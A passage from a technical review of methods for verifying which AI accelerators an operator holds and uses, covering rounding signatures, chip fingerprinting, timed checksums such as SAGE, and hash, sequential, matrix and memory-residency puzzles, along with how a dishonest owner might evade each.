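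Rounding behavior identifies the design of a matrix unit, but not how many units are enabled or how fast they run. The SXM and PCIe versions of the H100 share a die design, so they should round identically, even though the PCIe version's peak throughput is about a quarter lower. A verifier would need a speed test or a count of multiprocessors to tell them apart.

### Identifying the chip from a model's output

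These differences can affect an AI model's output. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the chip and software from that output alone. They had in mind a customer who pays for a model running on H100s and wants to know whether the provider is using something cheaper.

One method searches for border inputs, which are images that a model labels differently on different systems. It starts with an ordinary image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to push the two systems towards different labels. The same classifier might then label the resulting image "frog" when it runs in FP16 and "plane" in an 8-bit format.

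The other method uses logits, the scores a model gives to each possible answer. It splits each score into its sign, exponent and fraction, and trains a classifier to recognise the patterns each system produces. It worked better for language models, where the search for border inputs was unstable.

The main tests were white-box, meaning the customer knows which model the provider runs and can run the same one on reference chips. The table shows the results for language models. Each setup is a combination of chip, number format and other software choices.

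| Chips | Setups | Accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, A6000 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| A100, A6000, L40S | 18 | 83.9% | 5.6% |
| L40, A40 | 16 | 99.1% | 6.3% |
| MI300X, H100, L40, A40 | 8 | 97.3% | 12.5% |
| Amazon Inferentia, MI300X, H100 | 6 | 96.4% | 16.7% |

In the 18-way test, the classifier identified every BF16 setup perfectly but got only 64–74% of the FP16 cases right. The published scores don't show how often it confused two chips and how often it confused two programs on the same chip.

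The tests with chips from several vendors have another weakness, because the classifier may have partly learned to recognise how the model was divided among chips. Zhang and colleagues ran a 70-billion-parameter model on two MI300Xs, four H100s, eight L40s or eight A40s, and dividing a model among a different number of chips can change the order of additions. The L40 and A40 systems are a fairer comparison because they had the same number of chips and divided the model in the same way. The classifier was right at least 92% of the time on each L40 and A40 setup.

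In the black-box tests, the customer doesn't know the model, so the researchers trained the classifier on some models and tested it on others. These tests distinguished number formats. For language models, average accuracy across four formats ranged from 22.7% to 60.3%, depending on the models, compared with 25% for guessing. The abstract reports results up to three times better than chance and concludes that inferring the GPU type is feasible, although the black-box tests didn't distinguish GPUs.

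Neither white-box method could distinguish a Quadro RTX 8000 from a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, which belong to the same generation. Batch size, the number of requests the chip processes together, changed the logits so much that the reference system had to use the same batch size as the system being checked. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a provider could hide the pattern by flipping random bits in the logits, with little downside.

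*Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) shows that a GPU can be identified without logits. The researchers asked three small language models yes-or-no questions, had them repeat sentences, and gave them other tasks in which a tiny numerical difference can change a word. They compared 30 combinations of software and GPU (H100, A100 or L4). When the models always chose the most likely next word, their classifier identified the GPU every time, and about a hundred prompts were enough.

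That perfect score came from systems whose answers were already in the training data. When the classifier had not seen the batch size before, it identified the GPU 97% of the time for one language model but only 68% for another. When the language model's word choice was partly random, as it usually is in chatbots, average accuracy fell to 58–78%, depending on the amount of randomness. Guessing would give 33%. The method also requires the customer to reproduce the provider's software, which Wimbauer and colleagues say is infeasible for the private systems of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

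The same software on the same type of chip can give different answers. *DiFR* (2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, and gave 80 different replies. One cause is that the other requests in a batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. An unexpected answer is therefore weak evidence of a different chip unless the verifier controls the software and the batch.

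### Exact simulators and imitation

A verifier can avoid most of these complications by testing the matrix units directly. Xie and colleagues wrote a simulator, MMA-Sim, that reproduces the matrix arithmetic of ten NVIDIA and AMD designs. They compared it with real GPUs on more than a million random inputs for each instruction, and every bit matched except in some codes for invalid results. Khattak and Mikaitis also published software models that matched their GPUs on every test. Such large comparisons are necessary because small errors are easy to miss. Khattak and Mikaitis found that an earlier description of the V100's matrix units predicted the wrong result for 55% of random inputs.

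A verifier with such a simulator can calculate the result an H100 should produce without owning one or asking NVIDIA. The verifier could generate new matrices for each inspection, have the chip multiply them, and compare the results bit by bit with the simulator's output.

The prover can use the same simulator to calculate another chip's results with ordinary arithmetic. For one small test, any laptop could do this. Khattak and colleagues write that software settings can't make the matrix units of different chips give the same results, but the simulator doesn't use those units. Correct rounding therefore doesn't prove that the chip is present, and a prover could fake it for over-declaration or under-declaration.

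The verifier could make imitation harder by demanding a lot of arithmetic in a short time. On an A100, the ordinary units are about one eighth as fast as the matrix units in BF16, and simulating each step takes several ordinary operations. An owner who declared A100s as H100s would have to produce the H100's rounding at a speed that A100s can't reach even without imitation. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes adding a rounding signature to a timed test.

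Measuring speed is less useful against a developer that passes H100s off as A100s. An H100's peak speed is 3.2 times an A100's, so the developer could imitate the A100's arithmetic at about a third of the H100's normal speed and still answer as fast as an A100. The published simulators are probably much slower than that, because they were designed for accuracy. A faster imitation might use the H100's own matrix units. It could fill half of each group of 16 with zeros to copy the A100's groups of eight, which would halve the speed, but it would still have to remove the effect of the H100's extra binary place.

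### Access, software and records

Timing requires permission to run a program on the chip, while testing an AI model's output requires only the ability to send it requests. Output tests therefore suit customers better than inspectors. An inspector who can run programs would learn more by testing the matrix units directly.

Software can distort both the delays and the rounding. A lower core clock or a partition changes the delays but not how a matrix unit rounds a given sum. The rounding can depend on which instruction the test uses. Khattak and Mikaitis found that one common FP8 instruction makes an H100 convert the numbers to FP16 and use its 16-bit circuits, while another uses the FP8 circuits. The first instruction does the same on a B200, so a test using it would miss the main difference between the two chips. The verifier should inspect the final machine code to see which circuits the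 test will use.

A chip's rounding affects the numbers it produces, so evidence of the rounding can survive in saved results, whereas delays leave no trace in a trained model. If a developer kept the exact inputs and outputs of some matrix multiplications, a verifier could redo the multiplications months later and see which chip's rounding matches the saved outputs.

Identifying a chip from multiplications saved during training would be harder than testing the chip directly. A large matrix multiplication consists of many small ones, and the vendor's library chooses how to divide the work and combine the results. Khattak and Mikaitis's software does not reproduce those choices, so the verifier would need a record of them or have to repeat the calculation with the same library on a reference chip. Zhang et al. and Wimbauer et al. tested AI models that had already been trained, so their accuracy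 figures may not apply to records from training. A dishonest developer could also repeat the saved multiplications on a different chip, or in a simulator, and keep those results instead.

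## Telling one chip from another of the same model

How a chip rounds can show that it is an H100, but not which H100 it is. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, a prover can hand the rounding test to another GPU of the same model and still pass. The paper treats this as acceptable, but it is not acceptable for compute accounting, which also requires counting the chips.

A developer could move the same chips between two halls that inspectors visit on different days, or swap chips after an inspection. Testing every chip at the same moment would defeat the first trick, but the verifier has to recognise each chip on a later visit to catch the second. A device fingerprint could let the verifier do this without a vendor's serial number or key.

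### How one design produces different chips

Chips of the same model differ slightly in how fast their transistors switch and how much current they leak, and a GPU's power management turns this into a difference in speed. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha, Guliani and colleagues, 2022) describes this effect in two V100s multiplying the same matrices at the same temperature, 44 °C. Both sped up until they reached their 300-watt limit, then slowed down to stay under it. One settled at 1,327 MHz and the other at 1,440 MHz, which made an 8% difference in speed.

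The same study measured most of the GPUs in five large clusters, including the Summit supercomputer with its 27,648 V100s. Matrix speed typically varied by 7–9% within a cluster. *ClusterBench* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) found a variation of up to 5% on newer machines, including 304 A100s and 384 H100s. The memory test did not push the chips to their power limit, so memory bandwidth varied by less than 0.05%, too little to tell them apart.

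Speed alone can't identify a chip either. On Summit, repeated runs on one GPU typically differed by 0.12%, so an 8% range contains about 67 distinguishable speeds. On average, more than 400 of Summit's GPUs would share each speed.

A fingerprint needs many measurements from each chip. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) reports L2 cache read times for each of the 142 multiprocessors on two L40s. The two cards' average delays were almost equal, at 277.5 and 277.8 cycles. But the differences between matching multiprocessors had a standard deviation of 12.4 cycles, while repeated measurements varied by less than 0.01 cycles. A classifier distinguished the two cards every time.

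Some of that difference may come from the units that NVIDIA disabled. The L40's die has 144 multiprocessors, two of which are switched off, and there are 10,296 ways to choose those two. In a fleet of 100,000 L40s, about ten cards would share each combination on average, so identifying a single card would also require a fingerprint that reflects finer differences. The two cards also ran different drivers in different machines, and a comparison of two cards can't rule out that the drivers or machines contributed to the difference.

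### Fingerprints from a web browser

Researchers first looked for such patterns in ordinary PC parts. In *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*, Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen (2015) searched for physically unclonable functions, which are circuits whose behaviour depends on random variations in manufacturing, and found usable ones in NVIDIA GPUs.

*DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) showed that a website could fingerprint a visitor's GPU. Its script has the browser draw several points at once. One point requires a slow calculation and the others almost none, so the drawing time depends mainly on the compute unit that handles the slow point. The script repeats this with different points and records the times. For some GPUs it slows several points together, which also reveals how the units compete with each other.

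The researchers tested 88 computers and phones in nine groups of near-identical devices, and then 2,550 volunteers' devices over seven months. The table shows some of the results.

| Devices | Number | Accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCs with an NVIDIA GTX 1650 | 10 | 95.8% | 10% |
| PCs with Intel HD Graphics 4600 | 23 | 63.7% | 4.3% |
| Mac minis with an Apple M1 | 4 | 73.1% | 25% |
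| Volunteers' devices, one earlier session each | about 2,000 | 5.4% | 0.05% |

To check that the pattern came from the chip, Laor and colleagues swapped the processors of two PCs whose GPUs were part of the main processor. The classifier then identified each PC as the one its processor had come from. Swapping the hard drives instead did not change the classifier's results.

Later methods use races instead of timers. *LockedApart* (Laor and Oren, 2025) has GPU threads compete for a lock and records the order in which they get it. On six identical PCs with GTX 1650s, this was 16 times faster than the drawing method and about 1.5 times as accurate in the Chrome browser. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting* (Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz, 2025) uses a race to increment a counter, and identified a device from a pool of 500 with 70% accuracy.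 Races suit a verifier because they need no timer, which the prover's software could distort.

### The counter race on data-centre GPUs

Tee and Happel adapted the counter race for data-centre GPUs in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. They wanted to confirm which chip was answering a location check without relying on a key that someone might extract from the chip.

The verifier sends the chip a number called a seed. In each round, the seed determines which thread on each multiprocessor takes part and how long it waits. The thread then adds one to a counter that all the multiprocessors share and records the value it found there. A multiprocessor that reaches the counter sooner records a lower value. The program repeats this for many rounds, periodically resynchronizing the multiprocessors, and joins all the recorded values into one fingerprint.

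To compare two fingerprints, the verifier adds up the differences between their values. Suppose four multiprocessors on chip A recorded 0, 2, 1, 3 at registration, and the same four on chip B recorded 3, 1, 2, 0. A new test gives 0, 1, 2, 3. Its distance from A's record is 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, and its distance from B's is 3 + 0 + 0 + 3 = 6, so A is the better match.

Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s and ran the program ten times per seed on each chip, using two seeds, for 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For every chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the registered record and the other two as later tests, then averaged the results over the possible splits. A test run's closest record belonged to the chip that produced it 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). When they used the better match from two test runs, accuracy rose to 100% (98.5% to 100%).

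Those intervals are too narrow for claims about other chips. They match a calculation that treats the 480 runs, or 240 pairs of runs, as independent trials, so they apply to further runs on these 24 H200s under the same conditions. For a claim about H200s in general, the sample size is closer to 24.

### Registration and fresh seeds

Tee and Happel propose registering each chip before it is sold. The registrar would run the program with many random seeds and store the responses. At each later check, the verifier would send one of those seeds and compare the new response with the stored one.

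The verifier must use each seed only once. Otherwise, the owner could save the chip's response, move the chip elsewhere and send the saved copy when the seed is reused. In a separate test of eight GPUs with 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints, so a response saved from one seed would not pass for a response to another.

The owner also must not be able to record every possible response in advance. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion values, and running them all would take one chip nearly 400 years. But the registrar's list of seeds is much shorter, so it has to stay secret. Weekly checks for five years would need 260 seeds. With eight runs of each, registration would take about 100 minutes per chip.

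The verifier can't easily add seeds later. If it runs new ones on the owner's machine, the owner can save those responses too, unless the verifier controls the host computer during the session.

The program's running time should also be steady. An owner who has moved the registered chip could leave a substitute in its place that forwards each seed to the real one. The verifier would notice the added delay only if it exceeded the normal variation in running time. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km per second, so a 1% variation in a 2.9-second run, or 29 milliseconds, could hide a round trip to a chip 2,900 km away. Overclocking the registered chip by 1% would save about as much time. Tee and Happel give the approximate running time but not how much it varies.

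### From 24 chips to 100,000

N chips form N(N − 1)/2 pairs that a verifier might confuse. That is 276 pairs for 24 chips and about 5 billion for 100,000.

Suppose the verifier accepts a match whenever two fingerprints are closer than a fixed distance, and that this rule would have produced no false matches among the 276 pairs in the test. If the pairs were independent, the upper limit on the true false-match rate would be about 3/276, or 1%, at 95% confidence. The actual limit is higher because each chip belongs to 23 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The table shows what different rates would mean for a fleet of 100,000 chips.

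| False-match rate per pair | Chance that a random substitute passes | Lookalikes of one chip | Lookalike pairs in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 1,000 | 50 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0001% | 0.1 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 5 billion | 0.00000002% | 0.00002 | 1 |

The small test can't show which row applies, but the verifier may not need the last row. If the owner says "this is chip 4,711", the verifier only has to compare the chip's response with one record. Even with a 1% false-match rate, that comparison would expose 99 of every 100 random substitutes, so an owner who swapped thousands of chips would almost certainly get caught. Identifying an unlabelled chip is much harder, because each of the 100,000 records is another chance of a false match.

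A dishonest owner, however, would choose its substitutes deliberately. It could run its own seeds on the whole fleet, look for pairs of similar chips, and use one chip in each pair to stand in for the other. At a rate of one in a million, the fleet might contain 5,000 such pairs.

Combining several seeds should reduce errors. If errors on different seeds were independent, five seeds with a 1% error rate each would give a combined rate of one in 10 billion, or about half a lookalike pair in the fleet on average. But chips that respond alike to one seed may also respond alike to others, and nobody has measured how often this happens in a large fleet. Using five seeds per check would also increase registration time from 100 minutes to over eight hours per chip.

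Tee and Happel tested only searching, in which their program picks the closest match among the registered chips. It would therefore also assign a registered identity to a chip it had never seen. Checking a claimed identity requires a cut-off for how close the match must be, and a stricter cut-off rejects more honest chips. In a 2026 extension in *DrawnApart*, Laor, Mehanna and colleagues checked whether browser visitors had the type of GPU they claimed, which is easier than recognising one chip. A cut-off that caught 99% of false claims accepted only 19.4% of honest visits. An inspector has better access than a website and can repeat a three-second test, but would still need to know how often genuine chips fail it.

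### Whether a fingerprint lasts

An inspector may return months later, after the chip has run hot, restarted many times and received new drivers. Tee and Happel say they still have to test the effects of transport, power cycling, temperature and the chip's whole working life.

Restarts are a particular concern because they can change the fingerprint. Laor and colleagues trained their classifier on ten PCs and then restarted them. Accuracy dropped to 50.3%, compared with a best result of 93% for the same group without a restart. The pattern stayed the same on some PCs but changed considerably with each restart on others. The browser or the graphics software may be the cause, and the counter race may avoid the problem. But a fingerprint that changed this often would produce many false alarms.

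Software updates can have a similar effect. A classifier trained on one major version of Chrome was about 90% accurate on that version and about 60% on the next. Training it on both versions restored its accuracy to about 90%. An inspector could likewise keep a trusted reference chip, install each new driver on it, and measure how its responses change. That would help only if the driver affected all chips in a similar way.

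Evidence on temperature is mixed. DrawnApart's accuracy did not change between 26.4 °C and 37 °C, but that range is below the roughly 53 °C that water-cooled H100s reached under load in Ujeniya and colleagues' study. In the same study, hotter chips were slower among the air-cooled A100s but not among the H100s. On the L40, the average delay of each multiprocessor stayed the same after an hour of full load, as it did in the six-hour RTX 5090 run, but finer details shifted. Alpay and Başaran trained a classifier on an idle card to recognise individual multiprocessors. Under load it was right only 8.5% of the time, which rose to 91.4% after they retrained it on measurements taken under load. A verifier should therefore register and test chips under the same load.

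Ageing is the least understood of these effects. Sinha and colleagues found that slow GPUs tended to stay slow, and that eight of the ten worst at matrix multiplication were also outliers when training an image model. But they tested each application only for weeks. Ujeniya and colleagues now test whole clusters every two weeks, and leave open how the results will change over a cluster's lifetime. Such records could show whether a chip drifts gradually or changes abruptly. If it drifts, a verifier could update the chip's fingerprint at each visit, but an abrupt change would look like a swap.

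### Imitating a registered chip

A fingerprint is secure only if nobody can produce the right response without the chip. The chip's owner could run the program on it about 30,000 times a day with seeds the owner chooses, and use the results to train a model that predicts responses to new seeds. The predictions wouldn't have to be perfect, since the verifier must tolerate some noise even from the real chip.

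The L40 measurements suggest that parts of a chip's behaviour are simple enough to copy. Alpay and Başaran timed 142 multiprocessors reading from 256 locations, which gave 36,352 delays. A formula with two numbers for each multiprocessor and two for each location, about 800 in all, reproduced 98% of the variation in those delays. A computer that stored the 800 numbers could report most of the chip's delays without measuring anything.

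The counter race should be harder to predict, because the seed changes the waiting times and the multiprocessors interfere with one another. Still, if delays like those on the L40 largely decide which multiprocessor reaches the counter first, a model could predict many of the results. Tee and Happel developed their program by trial and error rather than from understanding the chip in detail, and they call for repeated attempts to break it. They also suggest keeping several fingerprinting programs in reserve, so that an owner who has learned to imitate one can't be sure which the verifier will send next.

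### Who could register the chips

The program needs no vendor key, so parties other than the vendor can register chips, though the vendor is the obvious choice because it handles every chip before sale. A server manufacturer could run the program during assembly, or an independent inspector could run it when the chips arrive at a data centre. Data centres already test new clusters before accepting them, and Ujeniya and colleagues' software can send the same test to every GPU. A cloud customer could register the accelerators it rents and check later whether the provider has swapped them, as Alpay and Alpay propose.

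The later a chip is registered, the more opportunity its owner has to cheat beforehand. An inspector who registers 10,000 chips at a data centre can recognise them afterwards, but can't tell whether another 5,000 were diverted on the way. Detecting that would require delivery records or a registrar nearer the factory. The inspector would also have to confirm each chip's model at registration, since fingerprinting works just as reliably on a mislabelled chip as on a genuine one.

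The registrar must also prevent the owner from registering one chip under two numbers. Comparing every new fingerprint with all the earlier ones would bring back the problem of 5 billion pairs. It would be simpler to seal each chip after registering it, or to register a whole hall at once, with a different secret seed for each chip and too little time for any chip to answer twice.

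## Timed challenges on machines that are not trusted

In a timed challenge, the verifier sends a task that the owner can't predict, and accepts the answer only if it is correct and arrives before a deadline. If even the fastest method would keep the whole chip busy until then, a correct and prompt answer shows that such a chip was present and free. A registrar can test a whole hall of accelerators this way by challenging them all at once and leaving no chip enough time to answer twice.

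Suppose a chip can do 1,000 steps per second and the task takes 1,000 steps. With a deadline of 1.05 seconds, the owner could spend at most about 5% of the chip's capacity on something else. A chip half as fast would need two seconds and miss the deadline. The argument fails if the owner knows a method that takes fewer steps or has a faster chip than the verifier thinks.

A timed challenge requires less trust in the prover's software than a microbenchmark does. The verifier times the response on its own clock and checks the answer, so an owner gains nothing by altering the driver or the test program if the change slows the answer.

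### Software that checks itself

Security researchers first developed this approach for ordinary processors and called it software-based attestation. To let a verifier check that a machine is running a certain program unaltered, the program calculates a checksum of its own code, a number that almost always changes if any part it reads has changed. SWATT, published in 2004 for small embedded devices, read the device's whole memory in an unpredictable order. To hide altered code, an attacker had to inspect every read and redirect some of them, which took extra time. Pioneer followed in 2005 with a checksum designed specifically for Intel's Pentium 4 processor.

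Doku and Dinda (2025), in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, call both schemes largely heuristic because neither has a proven limit on how much extra work an attacker could hide. Their own system runs on a small ARM board and uses a calculation with a proven minimum running time in a simplified processor model. It checked 192 KB of memory in about ten seconds, timed by a separate microcontroller. It needed a fixed clock speed and inactive peripherals, because ordinary variations in speed can mask an attacker's delay.

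### How SAGE tests a GPU

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to GPUs, using NVIDIA's A100. A revised version appeared at USENIX ATC in 2023.

The verifier copies a checksum program into the GPU's memory, sends each of the 108 multiprocessors its own random number, and starts a clock. The program checksums 524,288 bytes of memory, which hold its own code followed by random filler. Each thread starts its checksum from the random number and updates it 100,000 times in a loop. On each pass, it uses the current checksum to choose an address in that memory, reads the value there and adds it to the checksum. The next address depends on all the earlier results, so the owner can't work out in advance which reads will land on an altered instruction.

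A read can take 250 to 500 cycles, and if the chip sat idle for that long, the owner could use the spare time. Each thread therefore fills the wait with a long series of additions and shifts, which move a number's binary digits left or right. The results also go into the checksum, and they depend on the order of the operations. Starting from 3, shifting left one place and then adding 1 gives 7, but adding 1 and then shifting gives 8.

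The program also uses all of the GPU's registers, the small stores that hold the numbers in current use. It runs 2,048 threads on each multiprocessor, the most an A100 allows, and gives each thread 32 registers, which takes up all 65,536 in the multiprocessor. An altered program that needed more would have to use scratch memory, where an access takes about 30 cycles instead of 4.

At the end, the threads combine their checksums into one number. The verifier calculates the same number on a CPU, then checks the GPU's result and how long it took. If the GPU passes, it sets up a secret key with the verifier and afterwards accepts only commands authenticated with that key. A verifier could run its own cache tests in this protected state, making it harder for the owner to alter the tests.

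A timed challenge requires a program that nobody else can make faster. NVIDIA keeps the A100's instruction set closed, so Ivanov and colleagues had to work out the format of its machine code and write the loop by hand. Their version ran about 230% faster than one produced by NVIDIA's compiler. If a verifier had set the deadline using the compiler's version, an owner running the faster one would have had most of that time left to misuse.

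### The effect of one extra instruction

The expected time follows from the chip's design. An A100 multiprocessor handles its threads in 64 groups of 32 and can start instructions for four groups each cycle. The loop has 428 instructions, so 100,000 passes need at least 685 million cycles. At the A100's top speed of 1.41 GHz, that is 0.486 seconds.

Over 100 runs, Ivanov and colleagues measured an average of 0.4941 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.0009. They set the limit 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds, and estimate that an honest GPU would exceed it about 0.5% of the time. That would cause about 50 false alarms in a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, and a second run would clear most of them.

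Adding a single instruction that does nothing raised the average time to 0.4977 seconds. Even the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds, just over the limit.

The test is very sensitive, but the fastest altered run missed the deadline by only 0.2 milliseconds. The result may also depend on where the instruction is added. One more instruction in 428 is 0.23% more work, which alone would raise the average to about 0.4953 seconds, still within the limit. The actual slowdown was three times as large, probably because the extra instruction disrupted the order in which the chip fills its arithmetic units. The experiment doesn't rule out that a less disruptive alteration could meet the deadline.

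Another weakness of the basic program is that the owner could keep a clean copy for the checksum to read while the chip runs an altered copy from elsewhere in memory. To prevent this, Ivanov and colleagues wrote a self-modifying version, which uses the current checksum to rewrite one of its own instructions on every pass. An owner running a second copy would have to keep changing both, which would take extra time.

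This was difficult on the A100 because the chip caches recently used instructions and would keep running the old one. The researchers found no direct way to clear the cache, so they made the loop too large to fit in it. The chip then spent much of its time waiting for instructions and reached only 75% of its peak rate.

| Version of the checksum | Instructions in the loop | Average time on the A100 | Share of peak | Time to check on an AMD CPU | Time to check on an Intel CPU |
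|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 428 | 0.4941 s | 99% | 21.6 s | 102 s |
| Basic, one instruction added | 429 | 0.4977 s | 98% | 21.6 s | 102 s |
| Self-modifying | 8,342 | 0.1309 s | 75% | 9.99 s | 47 s |
| Self-modifying, with an inner loop | 8,342, plus 216 in the inner loop | 12.40 s | 100% | 497 s | 2,337 s |

One extra instruction in 8,342 would add about 0.01% to the work, which is less than the 0.18% variation in the basic version's timings. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that the longer loop makes an added instruction harder to notice. They did not repeat the tampering test on it, so the evidence that SAGE detects a single added instruction comes from the version without protection against copying.

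The inner loop brought the chip back to full speed, but checking the answer then took up to 39 minutes, which the researchers consider impractical. A verifier could reduce the wait by choosing the random numbers and calculating the answers before an inspection, but it would then have to keep them secret.

The checksum runs at 99% of peak, but nobody has proved that it can't be computed faster. A chip can be fully occupied even when a shorter calculation would give the same result. The 2022 paper concludes from the high utilisation that the steps can't be improved further, but the 2023 version drops this argument and suggests adapting the mathematical method that Doku and Dinda later built on.

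### What SAGE assumes

Ivanov and colleagues considered a user who trusts the hardware but fears that an attacker has altered the software. In compute accounting, the owner is the suspect, so their assumptions are harder to accept.

First, the verifier must already know the exact GPU model, its number of cores, its memory design and its clock speed. According to the 2023 paper, this is practical when the user or a trusted cloud provider manages the hardware. But a small error would matter. If the owner raised the clock by 1%, the checksum would finish about 5 milliseconds sooner, which is more than the 3.6 milliseconds that the extra instruction added in the experiment.

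This makes SAGE awkward for identifying a chip. A verifier might want to use it to protect the microbenchmarks that reveal the chip's model, but can't set the deadline without already knowing the model. A much weaker chip posing as an A100 should still fail. A stronger one could finish early and use the remaining time for something else, since meeting the deadline gives only a lower bound on what a chip can do. The checksum also doesn't use the Tensor Cores, so passing it doesn't confirm the peak matrix rate in the compute formula.

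The verifier's program must run on the same machine as the GPU, inside a protected area of an Intel CPU called an SGX enclave, which is designed to keep the owner's operating system from reading or altering its contents. SAGE therefore needs no keys from NVIDIA, but an outside party has to trust Intel's enclave and the keys used to authenticate it. Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX. An inspector could instead attach its own timing device, as Doku and Dinda did. The time limit in the A100 test is 2.3 milliseconds above the average, so a microsecond clock would be precise enough.

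SAGE also relies on the GPU and its surrounding software. In the 2022 paper, the verifier has to trust the GPU's driver and the NVIDIA software that starts programs. The 2023 version assumes that the attacker fully controls the host's software but can't use undocumented features, and the verifier still has to trust the GPU's hardware and firmware. This version also depends on NVIDIA's software keeping one kind of GPU memory out of the driver's reach, and a driver that the owner has altered might not keep that memory out of reach.

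### Puzzles that need no enclave

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared and colleagues study what a verifier can learn when it trusts neither the host computer nor the GPU. They ran four tests on a T4, a small NVIDIA data-centre card, and on an H100. They describe the tests as indicators of use, not proofs.

One test is a hash puzzle like those cryptocurrency miners solve. The verifier sends a random number, and the GPU hashes it with different inputs until a hash falls below a target. Finding a solution may take thousands of hashes, but checking it takes only one. The team used Argon2id, a hash function designed to need a lot of memory, and gave each thread 1 MB.

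The time per solution depends heavily on luck. If a chip averages ten seconds, one solution in ten will take less than about one second and another one in ten more than 23 seconds. The verifier therefore has to add up many solutions. If λ is the lowest acceptable number of solutions per second, Monfared and colleagues would accept the chip when its total time for n solutions is at most

χ²(2n, 1 − α) / 2λ

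plus an allowance for network delay. Here, χ²(2n, 1 − α) is a value from a standard statistical table, and α is the chance of rejecting a chip that works at exactly the minimum rate. They recommend at least 20 solutions. The table applies their rule with α = 5%.

| Solutions | Time limit compared with the expected time | Chip at 80% of the minimum rate passes | Chip at 50% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
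| 20 | 1.39 times | 72% | 7% |
| 400 | 1.08 times | 0.3% | almost never |

Twenty solutions would usually expose an owner who diverted half the chip, but not one who diverted a fifth of it. Detecting the smaller diversion takes hundreds of solutions, and the GPU has to work on puzzles the whole time.

Another test uses sequential puzzles, whose timing is much steadier. The GPU repeatedly squares a number and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. If it starts from 2 and divides by 77, the first four results are 4, 16, 25 and 9. Each step depends on the previous result, so extra cores can't speed up a single chain. Real puzzles use an enormous divisor whose factors must stay secret, because anyone who knew them could skip steps. The GPU also produces a short proof that lets the verifier check the answer without repeating every step.

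The researchers ran up to 256 chains at once on the T4 to occupy more of the chip. The solving times varied little and grew almost in proportion to the number of steps. But the chains use only the ordinary cores, and the researchers consider this puzzle easier to outsource than the hash puzzle.

### Checking a matrix product cheaply

A matrix puzzle comes closest to the work of AI training because it uses the Tensor Cores. The verifier's random number determines two large matrices, and the GPU multiplies them and hashes the product. If the hash is not below the target, the GPU derives two new matrices and tries again. In the H100 tests, each matrix had 32,768 rows and columns. Multiplying two matrices of this size requires about 7 × 10^13 FLOP, which takes at least 71 milliseconds at the peak rate of an H100 SXM.

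An ordinary computer would take far longer to repeat the multiplication, so Monfared and colleagues use a method that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. To check whether C is the product of A and B, the verifier picks a random column r of zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, then A by the result, and compares the resulting column with C times r. If C is correct, the two columns are equal.

Take these 2 × 2 matrices, written row by row:

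A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8)

The correct product is (19 22; 43 50). Suppose the prover returns (19 22; 43 51), whose last entry is wrong. If the verifier picks r = (0, 1), B times r is (6, 8), and A times that is (22, 50). The prover's matrix times r is (22, 51), which exposes the error. If the verifier picks r = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43), and the verifier misses the error. Two of the four possible choices of r expose it.

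Each round has at most a 1 in 2 chance of missing a wrong product. The researchers used five rounds, which reduces that chance to at most 1 in 32. Twenty rounds would reduce it to less than one in a million. For the H100 matrices, five rounds take about 3 × 10^10 operations, roughly 2,000 times fewer than the multiplication itself. In SAGE, by contrast, the verifier had to repeat the entire calculation.

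The check assumes exact arithmetic, but matrix units round their results, so even an honest prover's answer can be slightly off. Monfared and colleagues suggest either accepting small differences or using whole-number arithmetic with remainders. Accepting differences weakens the puzzle, because a prover could multiply once and then change the last digits of the product, within the tolerance, until the product's hash fell below the target. This would skip most of the multiplications the puzzle is supposed to require. Exact arithmetic prevents this, and the Tensor Cores in the A100 and H100 can multiply small whole numbers exactly.

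Returning the product is also difficult, because a matrix of this size takes up 4.3 GB with 32-bit numbers, and sending it over a network could take longer than the multiplication. The GPU could return a hash of the matrix before the deadline and the matrix itself afterwards. The hash would commit the prover to its answer, so the prover couldn't use the extra time to correct the matrix.

### Keeping data in memory

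The fourth test checks where data is stored. The verifier fills a large part of the GPU's HBM with random data. Later, at a moment the owner can't predict, the verifier sends a new random number, and the GPU has to hash that number together with the stored data. If the owner has moved the data to the host computer's memory to free up space, the GPU has to fetch it over a much slower link, and the answer arrives late.

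The owner must not know a rule that generates the data. Otherwise, the GPU could store only the rule and recreate the data when a challenge arrives.

Monfared and colleagues made 550 measurements on an H100 with 60 GB of data. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in host memory than when it was in HBM, with no overlap between the two sets of times. The gap remained clear when they ran the test remotely. A gap this large is far easier to detect than the few milliseconds in SAGE, and the verifier needs no enclave to measure it.

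The main comparison was between keeping all the data in HBM and none of it, but an owner might move only a small part out of HBM. If the delay shrank in proportion, moving 6 GB would add about 35 milliseconds, which could be hard to distinguish from network delay on a busy connection.

The wait between challenges was random, from zero to 120 seconds. Suppose an owner moved the data out just after each challenge and put it back ten seconds later. About 8% of the time, the next challenge would arrive before the data was back. The owner would probably escape detection once, but would have only about a 1% chance of escaping it 50 times in a row. Frequent random checks can therefore cover a long period even though each one takes little time.

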